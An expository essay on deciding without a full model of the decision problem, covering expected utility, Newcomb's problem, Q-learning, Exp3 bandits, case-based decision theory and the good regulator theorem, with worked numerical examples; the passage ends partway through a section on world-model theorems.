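# Deciding without a model of the decision problem, and whether action requires beliefs

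## What a decision problem is, and what it means to have a model of it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start with a description of what the agent can do, what the world might be like, how likely each possibility is and how much the agent values each result. Given that description, the agent can calculate what to choose. Three questions arise about agents that lack the description or cannot trust it. Can an agent specify how to choose without one? Does acting require beliefs at all? And what happens when an agent has to judge whether someone has corrupted its beliefs, using only those beliefs?

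### A used car and an inspector

Suppose a buyer is considering a used car that is either good or a lemon, and cannot tell which. Counting the price, buying a good car would leave the buyer 4,000 better off, and buying a lemon would leave them 6,000 worse off. Walking away changes nothing.

| | Good car | Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +4,000 | −6,000 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 |

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma traces this layout to Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. The rows are the buyer's options (also called acts). The columns are the states, which are conditions outside the buyer's control that affect the result. Each cell holds an outcome, and a utility is a number that measures how much the agent values that outcome. Here money stands in for utility. This is a simplification because a loss of 6,000 hurts a poor buyer more than a rich one.

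The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If being dry with free hands is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5 and being wet 0, then carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving it at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

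A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, with each one weighted by the credence in its column:

$$EU(A_i) = \sum_{j} p(S_j)\, u(O_{ij})$$

Here $A_i$ is an option, $S_j$ a state, and $O_{ij}$ the outcome of that option in that state. The standard rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. If the buyer's credence that the car is good is p, buying has an expected utility of 4,000p − 6,000(1 − p), or 10,000p − 6,000, and walking away has 0. So buying is the better option only if p exceeds 0.6. If p is 0.5, buying has an expected utility of −1,000, and the buyer should walk away.

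Suppose an honest inspector now checks the car and is right 90% of the time, whether the car is good or a lemon. At even odds, 50 out of 100 cars are good and 50 are lemons. The inspector passes 45 of the good cars and 5 of the lemons, so 45 of the 50 cars that pass are good. A pass raises the buyer's credence that the car is good from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected gain from buying becomes 0.9 × 4,000 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 3,000. A fail lowers the credence to 0.1, and buying would then lose 5,000 on average.

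"Buy after a pass, walk away after a fail" is an example of a policy, which assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Half the cars pass, so this policy earns 1,500 on average. The uninformed buyer earned nothing on average, so the buyer should pay up to 1,500 for the inspection. The same calculation shows when inspection is pointless. A buyer who starts with a credence below 1/7 should walk away even after a pass, and one who starts above about 0.93 should buy even after a fail. These results assume that the inspector is honest, but a seller could bribe the inspector.

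### What the buyer settled before drawing the table

The calculation is easy once the model is set up, but setting it up is hard, starting with the list of options. The buyer could add a row that reads "buy a good car", with 4,000 in it, and that row would always win. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives the example of a walker who finds a bush of blueberries that, for all the walker knows, are poisonous tutsan berries. The walker can eat a blueberry, but evaluating the act under that description leaves out the risk of poison. So an option must contain nothing the agent is unsure of, and the list must still distinguish every available act from every other. Schwarz argues that these two requirements often conflict, to the point where no adequate list seems to exist. An agent can also be wrong about which options are available. If someone believes the options are A and B when they are really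 A and C, and A is the worst of the three, it seems odd to recommend C, which the agent has never thought of, and pointless to recommend B, which is impossible.

The columns raise a similar problem. Thoma's example is a decision about whether to live on a boat for a year, with one column for a seaworthy boat and one for an unseaworthy boat. She calls it "hopelessly underspecified" because she would also care how much money she had. Savage wanted the columns, or states, to include everything relevant to the agent, and he called a problem with such states a "grand world" problem. Real people solve "small world" problems with a few coarse columns. The philosopher James Joyce, as Thoma reports, holds that this is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the small problem has the same solution as the grand one. That condition is sensible, but it requires a justified belief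 about a problem the agent has never formulated.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, described a worse case in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. An agent is trying to learn which of its hypotheses is correct, but none of them is, because the world is "much more complex than any model could possibly capture". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives a reason to expect this in general. An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store a fully accurate description of it. The usual method of learning is to list the possible worlds and rule out those that observation contradicts, but this agent's list does not include the true one. The car buyer who has columns for "good" and "lemon" but none for "stolen" is in this position, and the inspector's report on the engine will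 not tell the buyer whether the car is stolen.

Suppose the buyer can say only that the chance of a good car is between 0.5 and 0.8. The expected gain from buying is then anywhere from −1,000 to 2,000, so the formula does not determine whether to buy. One response is to keep the whole set of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest possible expected gain is highest, which here means walking away. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, and that the philosopher Isaac Levi named such sets, when closed and convex, credal sets.

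The rule can also make an agent earn less, and a recent experiment measured how much. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working version of infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy helped to develop and that uses this kind of worst-case evaluation. Their agents chose repeatedly between two gambles, the better of which might hide a trap, a rare catastrophic loss. They measured regret, which is how much less an agent earned than the best policy with full knowledge would have. When the trap was almost always there and an ordinary agent began 99% sure that it was not, that agent's median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the worst-case agent. When the trap was almost never there and the ordinary agent correctly believed this, its median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for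 the worst-case agent. In both conditions the experimenters supplied the list of possible worlds, so the worst-case agent did without a single probability but still needed the rest of the table.

The table also assumes that each act has one outcome in each column, and that which column is the actual one doesn't depend on the row the buyer picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against each assumption. If someone turns down a bet on a coin and nobody tosses it, there may be no fact about what the bet would have paid. And in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the column depends on what a predictor expected the chooser to do. The predictor offers an open box with $1,000 and a closed box that holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the chooser to leave the open box alone. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But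 if the predictor is right about nine in ten choosers of each kind, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as evidence about what the closed box holds, and take only that box. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice brings about, and take both. The car buyer faces a milder version of this problem if the dealer saves the lemons for customers who look eager.

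### Kosoy's objection, and the case for an ideal first

The debate over Newcomb's problem assumes that the chooser knows how the predictor works. Kosoy asks where that knowledge came from. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she objects that decision theorists separate learning a model of the world from deciding with it, ignore the learning, and assume the model has a convenient form, such as a causal diagram. She thinks "the two problems cannot be decoupled", because a type of model is meaningful only together with a method by which an agent could learn models of that type. Demski replied that he "very much" agreed.

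Her main example is Newcomb's problem played over and over. She argues that an agent that learns from reward will end up taking one box because that brings the money. The agent comes to treat taking one box as a cause of the money being there. This is physically false, but it is the model that the agent's experience supports, and the philosophers' dispute about causation never comes up.

The example as stated is too general. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies a predictor that responds to the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action. In their version the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open box holds 5. Whatever the current policy is, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. A learner that estimates what each action yields, never stops trying each, and increasingly favors the one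 that looks better can therefore settle only on taking both boxes. That yields 5 a round, whereas always taking one box would yield 10. Kosoy's conclusion still holds if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. She had conceded in the same thread that a predictor who responds to probabilities is a harder case, since an agent can hardly discover from experience that the predictor does so. The correction arguably supports her general point that what the agent ought to do in "Newcomb's problem" is not fully specified until someone says what the agent can learn.

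She proposes letting agents learn incomplete models, which describe some of what happens and leave the rest open. Her example is a blackmailer who predicts well and writes to a homeowner only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Owners who get the letter and pay therefore have no termites, which makes paying look attractive even though it has no effect on termites. Over many rounds, an agent can learn the incomplete model "termites come with probability p, whether or not I get a letter and whether or not I pay". If termites cost c, this model guarantees that an agent that refuses to pay loses at most pc on average. The incomplete model "if I pay, there will be no termites" also fits the observations, but it leaves open whether a letter will come, so it guarantees nothing better than a loss of c. An agent that acts on the best guarantee therefore refuses to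 pay.

Demski did not fully agree. He worried about the last encounter of its kind, where no future reward remains to teach the agent anything, and he wanted an account on which an agent could still do well there. Chris Leong, another participant, questioned the objection itself, arguing that using a model that separates learning from deciding does not commit anyone to believing they are separate, just as using calculus to find the volume of a sphere does not commit anyone to believing that space is infinitely divisible. That seems right about the car buyer, who loses little by treating 90% as a given, but it helps less with Newcomb's problem, where the whole dispute is about which approximation to use.

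In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want a precisely defined process that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Nobody could run this process. One version they discuss needs an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, which they accept because the process is meant as a definition. They argue that someone who cannot state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build shortcuts for finding it, and that testing the shortcuts is no substitute. They cite a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

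They also respond to the suggestion that a capable agent could repair its own way of deciding. For example, an agent that reasons causally and can rewrite itself might be about to play a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate) against an exact copy of itself. It would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy would inherit the change, but it would refuse the same rewrite afterward, because it would then regard the copy's choice as independent of its own. An agent judges improvements by the theory it started with, and more experience does not necessarily change that.

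Thoma draws a distinction that resolves part of this disagreement. A normative theory settles whether an act was rational, while an action-guiding theory is one an agent can use while deciding, and a theory can do the first well but not the second. Soares and Fallenstein want a standard, which need not be usable. But the process they want takes as input the kind of description whose origin Kosoy asks about, and they say that they assume the sets of actions and observations as given. If no agent could come to have such a description, it is hard to see what a practical method would be approximating. Kosoy's own programme has so far had the same difficulty. When Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, they gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so by their own account it had nothing to learn. It correctly took one box whenever the accuracy was above 0.55.

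### Three things "without a model" can mean

Here, a model is a representation of the situation that specifies what each option would lead to, or how likely each result is. Suppose a car buyer carries a card that reads "buy if the inspector passes the car, otherwise walk away". The card lists no probabilities or payoffs, and the buyer follows it without working anything out, so the buyer decides without consulting a model in this sense. A rule of repeating whatever has worked well in the past could also be model-free.

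But the buyer's sister relied on a model when she wrote the card, since she used the table, the even odds and the inspector's 90%. So a procedure that consults no model can still be chosen by someone who relied on one. Conversely, a buyer who finds a spreadsheet full of probabilities in a desk drawer, and uses it because it was there, follows a procedure that consults a model but didn't rely on a model to choose it.

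The remaining meaning concerns behaviour. Someone who watches the buyer follow the card, knows the payoffs and assumes that the buyer is maximising expected utility can infer that the buyer's credence in a good car is above 0.6 after a pass and below 0.6 after a fail. That is a very crude model, but a longer card, with a separate line for every possible loss on a lemon, would reveal more. If the buyer buys after a pass only when the possible loss is below 36,000, the observer can infer a credence of 0.9, because 0.9 × 4,000 equals 0.1 × 36,000. An observer who also knows that the odds began even can work out the inspector's accuracy, although the buyer still only looks up a line on a card. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a theorem of this type: from the policy of any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can extract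 a predictive model of its environment.

An answer for one of these meanings may not hold for the others. A proof that competent behaviour encodes a model does not refute the claim that the agent never consults one. And even if an agent works well by following a card, its owner may have needed to know about used cars to write it.

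## Choosing actions from feedback or from similar past cases

An agent can learn which actions to choose without a model by trying them and keeping track of how well they turn out. Computer scientists and economists have worked out exact rules for this, which differ mainly in what the agent has to store. Q-learning requires a value for each action in each situation, Exp3 requires one weight per action, and case-based decision theory requires a memory of past cases and a way to judge which ones resemble the present situation.

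### Q-learning

Take a taxi driver whose car is either in good repair or run-down. Each month the driver either works or pays for a service. A driver who follows Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each situation and action, so four numbers here. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call s a state, but unlike the states in the car buyer's table, it is something the agent can observe. After each month the driver corrects one number, using the rule that Bell and colleagues give in this form:

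$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here r is the reward the driver has just received, s′ is the new state, and the max term is the highest number now in the table for that state. The learning rate α determines how far the old number moves toward the new evidence. The discount factor γ is how much a reward of 1 that comes a month later is worth now.

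Suppose every number starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the first month the car is in good repair, and the driver works, earns 10 and wears the car down. The numbers for a run-down car are all still 0, so the value of working with a car in good repair becomes

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (10 + 0.9 \times 0) = 5.$$

In the second month the driver pays 2 for a service, which puts the car back in good repair. The highest number for that state is now 5, so the value of servicing a run-down car becomes

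$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-2 + 0.9 \times 5) = 1.25.$$

Servicing has so far only cost money, yet its value is positive because the update drew on the value of the state that the service led to. The driver used the fact that the service had restored the car in that one calculation, then discarded that fact. The table doesn't record what a service does to a car, which is why computer scientists call Q-learning model-free.

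The driver also needs a rule for choosing actions. Always taking the action with the highest value can fail. If the driver had first tried working in the run-down car and earned 1, the value of working would have risen to 0.5 while the value of servicing stayed at 0, and the driver would never have tried a service. A common remedy is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally.

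Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a nearly self-contained proof that the numbers in this process approach the correct values as long as the driver keeps trying every action in every state, shrinks α at a suitable rate, and works in a trade that does not change. If a run-down car always earns 1, the correct value of servicing it is about 36.8, so 1.25 is only an early estimate. Regehr and Ayoub note that programs such as the deep Q-network, which played Atari video games at a superhuman level, use variants of the method.

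### Exp3

The condition that the trade does not change is strong. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, had in mind a computer that repeatedly sends data across a network by one of several routes. How well each route performs depends on everyone else's traffic, and they doubted that any statistical assumption would fit it. So they let an adversary set the reward of every action in every round in advance, anywhere between 0 and 1. They study how well a learner can do when it sees only the reward of the action it takes.

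Their simplest answer is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The sender gives each of the K routes a weight of 1 and then repeats four steps.

1. Compute a probability for each route from its weight, where η is the share of choices that the sender makes completely at random:

$$p_i = (1-\eta)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{K}$$

2. Draw a route with these probabilities and observe its reward, $x_i$.
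3. Estimate the reward of the drawn route as $\hat{x}_i = x_i / p_i$, and that of every other route as 0.
4. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta \hat{x}_i / K)$.

The division in the third step corrects for the sender drawing some routes less often than others. Suppose a route would give a reward of 0.8 and has a 10% chance of being drawn. Its estimate is 8 when it is drawn and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. With two routes and η at 0.09, both probabilities start at 0.5. If the sender draws the first route and gets a reward of 0.8, the route's estimate is 1.6, its weight rises to about 1.075, and the probability of drawing it again rises to about 0.516.

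Auer and colleagues measure regret against the best single action in hindsight, meaning the one route that would have earned the most if the sender had used it in every round. For T rounds, with η set to $\sqrt{K \ln K / ((e-1)T)}$ or to 1 if that is smaller, they prove that

$$\text{expected regret} \le 2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$$

whatever rewards the adversary chose. With two routes and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 310, or 0.03 a round. Over 100 rounds it is about 31, which is 0.31 a round. A sender who tossed a coin every time would earn on average at least half of what the better route earns, so the coin's regret is at most 5,000 over 10,000 rounds and at most 50 over 100. Exp3's guarantee is therefore a huge improvement in the long run and a modest one in the short run. A cleverer algorithm would not help much, because Auer and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm and any T there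 are rewards that cause regret of the order of $\sqrt{KT}$.

The best single route is also a modest standard of comparison. If one route is perfect in odd rounds and useless in even rounds, and the other is the reverse, a sender who sticks to either route does half as well as one who knows the pattern. Auer and colleagues have a version of the algorithm with a guarantee relative to sequences of choices, but the guarantee weakens as the sequence switches more often.

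### Opponents who react

In the basic setting, the adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round. Auer and colleagues state that their results still hold if the adversary sets each round's rewards in response to the sender's past choices. The guarantee is then much less informative, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total with what another action would have earned in each round, given the actual history. But if the learner had taken the other action all along, the history would have been different, and the adversary would have reacted to that history instead.

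A learner can even exploit the flaw by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary makes every action worthless in the next round. A learner that repeats this action earns almost nothing, but its regret stays small because no other action would have earned anything in those rounds either.

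They propose policy regret instead. Let $x_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the reward in round t after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Arora and colleagues work with losses, but in terms of rewards their definition is

$$\max_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(y,\dots,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

The first term is what the learner would have earned by taking action y in every round, with the adversary reacting to those actions. When the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, the formula reduces to ordinary regret.

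No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose there are two actions, and the opponent works out which one the learner is more likely to take first. If the learner takes that action first, the reward in every later round is 0 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, it is 1. The learner has at least an even chance of getting 0 in every later round, so its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both actions give the same reward in any given round.

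Arora and colleagues show that a learner can limit policy regret if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. The learner picks an action, holds it for a block of rounds longer than m, and passes only the block's average reward to an algorithm such as Exp3. Actions from earlier blocks can then affect only the first m rounds of each block. With two actions, an opponent who remembers one round, and blocks of 16 rounds, their formula bounds policy regret over 10,000 rounds at about 1,880, or 0.19 a round. That is six times the bound on ordinary regret, but policy regret measures something the learner has reason to care about. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

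### Newcomb's problem, played repeatedly

Kosoy's claim that a learner will come to take one box in Newcomb's problem can be checked against particular learners. In Bell and colleagues' version, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. If the predictor instead forecasts each choice and is right nine times in ten, taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 6. A Q-learner that counts only the current round's reward stores only two numbers, which approach 9 and 6, and it ends up taking one box except when it explores. It has no model of the predictor, the boxes or the forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an experiment of this type with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and other standard learners. On versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, they learned whichever action had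 the higher expected payoff.

Kosoy thought that reinforcement learning looks like causal decision theory, because the learner's actions affect what it observes and nothing in its picture of the world causes the actions. Finnveden replied that learners without a model usually end up with the policy that evidential decision theory recommends. The learner only compares two averages, which does not require choosing between the theories.

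Kosoy's claim fails for Bell and colleagues' own predictor, who responds to the learner's probabilities, and it fails for a simpler one too. Suppose the predictor assumes that players repeat themselves, and fills the closed box if the player took one box last time. In any given round, taking both boxes then earns exactly 5 more than taking one. Rewards now range from 0 to 15, so Exp3's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 15 times 310, or about 4,650. Each round in which the player takes one box adds 5 to the regret, so a player who uses Exp3 takes one box in at most about 930 rounds on average. The bound therefore limits that player to at most about 5.5 a round, while someone who always took one box would earn 10.

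Holding each choice for ten rounds fixes this. Ten rounds of taking one box average 9 or 10 per round, depending on the choice in the previous block, and ten rounds of taking both average 5 or 6. A Q-learner can also succeed if its state includes its own last choice. Taking one box gives up 5 now but adds 10 to the next round's payoff, so its learned value is higher whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

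Demski worries about that threshold. If the encounters are far enough apart, or the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the immediate gain outweighs the later one and the learner takes both boxes. It prefers to do so in any particular encounter, but wishes it had been the kind of agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy replied that such an agent should take both boxes because it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain". She added that agents that start out ignorant need to discount slowly anyway, since otherwise they have no time to learn.

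Demski then raised the last encounter, after which there is no future reward to protect. Against the predictor who goes by the previous choice, taking both boxes in the last round is harmless, and the player collects 15. But a predictor who anticipates the last round leaves that round's box empty. Taking one box in the second-to-last round then earns nothing later, so the learner has no reason to do it, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty in that round too. Demski pointed out that this reasoning can extend back over many rounds.

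Demski and Kosoy still disagreed about a predictor who reads the agent's source code and gets even the first round right. Demski argued that steep discounting cannot justify taking both boxes there, because an agent built to take one would earn more immediately. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor was so good. She argued that it would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many such predictors, and would then again learn that taking one box brings the money. She had also said that if a predictor looks only at the code and ignores what the agent does, a learner will end up taking both. Demski suggested letting the agent spend part of its thinking time on smaller practice problems of the same kind, each scored separately, so that it could discover that deciding early and predictably gets better results. Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a way to build it.

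Learning from practice problems seems to answer the last-round problem, because it supplies the repetition that the actual situation lacks. It works only if the practice problems resemble the real one in the ways that matter, and the agent or its designer has to judge whether they do.

### Case-based decision theory

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice on such judgments. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), they propose that people evaluate an act by how well it turned out in similar situations. A case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. If M is the set of cases the agent remembers and p is the new problem, the value of an act is

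$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r),$$

where s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems, between 0 and 1, and u(r) is the utility of the result. The sum covers only cases in which someone chose a, and the agent picks the act with the highest total.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* uses the example of a couple hiring a nanny. A full decision table would need a column for every way in which every candidate might perform. Nobody draws up such a table, and the couple ask for references instead. Suppose Ana has two references, one from a family much like theirs (similarity 0.8) that was very pleased (utility 5) and one from a family with a newborn (similarity 0.3) that was unhappy (utility −4). Ben has one, from a very similar family (0.9) that was fairly pleased (3). Cleo has none. Weighting each utility by its similarity gives Ana a total of 0.8 × 5 − 0.3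 × 4 = 2.8, Ben 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and Cleo 0, so the couple hire Ana. If they had rated the newborn case at 0.4, Ana's total would have been 2.4 and they would have hired Ben.

The zero point of the utility scale matters too, which is unusual. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. Here zero is the line between results the agent would like to repeat and results it would rather avoid, and Gilboa and Schmeidler call it the aspiration level. Raising it lowers every remembered utility by the same amount:

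| Aspiration level | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0 | Ana |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | Ben |
| 4 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 0 | Cleo |

A demanding couple therefore choose the candidate they know nothing about, while an easily pleased couple stay with what has worked. Someone who finds an act that always meets their aspiration level will keep choosing it and never try the others, even if one of them is much better. This fits what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. *Case-Based Optimization* studies how the aspiration level might change with experience. Gilboa and Schmeidler show in their book that, under certain assumptions about how the level adjusts, someone who faces the same problem repeatedly ends up choosing the best act.

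Cleo's score of zero is a little artificial, since the couple might know something about nannies from the same agency. In *Act Similarity in CBDT*, Gilboa and Schmeidler apply similarity to a problem and an act together, so that the results of similar acts can count towards the value of an untried one. For example, a driver who has seen what happens to people who keep to the right in London can judge how keeping to the left would go in New York.

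Gilboa and Schmeidler think expected utility theory suits problems with known probabilities or obvious states. They propose case-based choice for what they call structural ignorance, where the states are neither given nor easy to construct. They also resist the idea that it is a second-rate method. A president deciding whether to send troops abroad may accept all of Savage's axioms and still have no sensible way to assign probabilities over a vast set of scenarios. Comparing the decision with past wars is then no less rational. That seems right as far as it goes, but their theory offers no more guidance on judging similarity than Savage's does on assigning probabilities.

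### What the agent still has to be given

All these methods start from a list of actions, and Gilboa and Schmeidler say they do not address where the list comes from. Exp3's bound grows with the length of the list. Over 10,000 rounds, it rises from 310 with two routes to about 5,640 with 100, which is more than half of the most the sender could earn. The methods also assume that the feedback is accurate. If someone has tampered with a taxi driver's meter, the driver will learn the wrong values, because the update rule has no step for checking the meter.

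The methods need different amounts of repetition. For a single round with two actions, Exp3's regret bound is about 3.1, but regret can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Q-learning needs many visits to every state. Case-based choice can begin after one relevant case, which is its main advantage, but the similarity measure has to make up for the missing data.

The learner must also be able to recover from its mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study learners whose surroundings may respond to their whole history, and trace the difficulty of such learning to traps, which are mistakes the learner cannot undo. They prove that a single policy can do as well as possible in every environment on a countable list if all of them are "value-stable", which roughly means that the learner can recover from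 its mistakes quickly. The opponent in Arora and colleagues' proof sets such a trap. Traps are a particular problem for Q-learning, because its convergence proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including those it cannot undo.

An agent with a model still faces this danger if the model is wrong. In Aryal and colleagues' trap experiment, ordinary rewards were 0 or 1 and the penalty for a catastrophe was 1,000. The agent that was wrongly confident there was no trap had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for an agent with an accurate prior. Remembered cases offer some protection that trial and error does not, because in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory they can come from other people or the news. An agent can therefore learn that an act is fatal from someone else's death.

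### Whether a learned value or a similarity is a belief

To believe something, in the sense used here, is to take it to be true. The taxi driver's numbers arguably count as beliefs, because Bell and colleagues describe the Q-function as predicting future reward, and a prediction can be right or wrong. The driver's value of 1.25 for a service was too low, and further updates would correct it. So a model-free agent can still make predictions.

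However, these predictions cover very little. Suppose a garage announces that the next service is free. Someone who believed that a service costs 2 and restores the car could immediately raise the service's value by 2. The Q-learner's table has no entry for the price, so the driver has to take the free service before the stored value is updated. The same happens if the driver stops caring about money. Decision theory separates what will happen from how good it would be, but the stored value combines them. The driver therefore has something like a belief about what a service is worth, but no belief about what it does. An observer might still be able to infer a fuller set of beliefs from the driver's choices, but the table would not contain them.

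Exp3's weights are even less like beliefs. A high weight reflects how well a route has performed so far. The guarantee holds even if past performance doesn't predict future performance, so a sender can follow Exp3 without expecting yesterday's best route to be the best today.

Similarity is the hardest to classify. It can do the same job as a credence. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that if someone's memory holds an imaginary case for each act in each state, and each case's similarity equals the probability of its state, the case-based formula gives the same answer as expected utility. The car buyer whose inspector has passed the car could store "bought it, it was good, gained 4,000" with a similarity of 0.9 and "bought it, it was a lemon, lost 6,000" with 0.1, which gives the same total as before, 3,000. But ordinarily similarities need not add up to 1, and each act draws on different cases.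 They also depend on what comes to mind. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's example, a voter thinking about the conflict in Bosnia gives the Korean War a similarity of zero if it never comes to mind, even if the voter would agree, when asked, that the two are similar. The zero seems to reflect the voter's memory rather than an opinion about the two wars.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that credences rest on similarity, rather than the reverse. A patient who asks how often an operation succeeds wants the figure for similar patients. No two patients are exactly alike, so someone has to decide which ones count as similar before calculating a frequency. This is a good argument that probabilities are not the starting point, but it gives weaker support to the idea that one can start without beliefs. On most accounts, judging two patients to be alike for the purposes of an operation already involves believing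 something about them.

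## Whether a capable agent must contain a model anyway

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't need to store a map of where a chair is if it can look at the chair whenever it needs to know. Richens and colleagues describe his view as saying that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that sense and act in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations of the world. They add that the success of model-free agents has largely supported this view. The opposing view is that any agent that performs well enough contains a model, whether or not anyone built one into it.

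### The good regulator theorem

The opposing idea is best known by the title of the paper that tried to prove it, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's results steady, such as a thermostat. The regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

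To see how the proof works, suppose a thermostat sometimes turns the heating on at 18 degrees and sometimes leaves it off. If the two actions lead to different room temperatures, the thermostat could make the outcomes steadier by always taking the action that leads to the more common temperature, so it isn't the best regulator. If both actions lead to the same temperature, a simpler regulator would stick to one. The best simple regulator's actions are therefore a function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby count such a function as a model. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings, insofar as it keeps its owner alive efficiently.

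Most of the criticism is about that use of the word "model". A wedge that holds a door open does the same thing whatever the wind does. A constant is a function, so the wedge counts as a model of the wind. Richens and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied the state would also qualify. He argues that the best simple regulator at most behaves like one that works out the state and then acts on it, and that it may not actually work out anything. The entropy measure is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 40 degrees scores as well as one that keeps it at 20.

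Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. In his view, a real model has to make predictions that represent features of the system, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, grant that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a version of the theorem in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. This preserves the slogan, but the model is now part of the observer's interpretation rather than the agent.

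Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator has to store a genuine model. For example, a mountain guide might survey the terrain in spring but learn only in summer where the clients want to go. If any difference in what the survey shows could matter for some destination, and the guide always chooses the best route and carries no more notes than necessary, then two surveys will produce different notes exactly when a perfect reasoner would assign different probabilities after seeing them. Having to prepare for many possible goals with limited room to store information forces the guide to keep a model.

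### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues also derive a model from a variety of goals, but they assume nothing about storage. Their model is an estimate, for each state s and action a, of the probability that a given state s′ comes next. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

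The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. An either-or goal consists of several sequences, and the agent has to complete only one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

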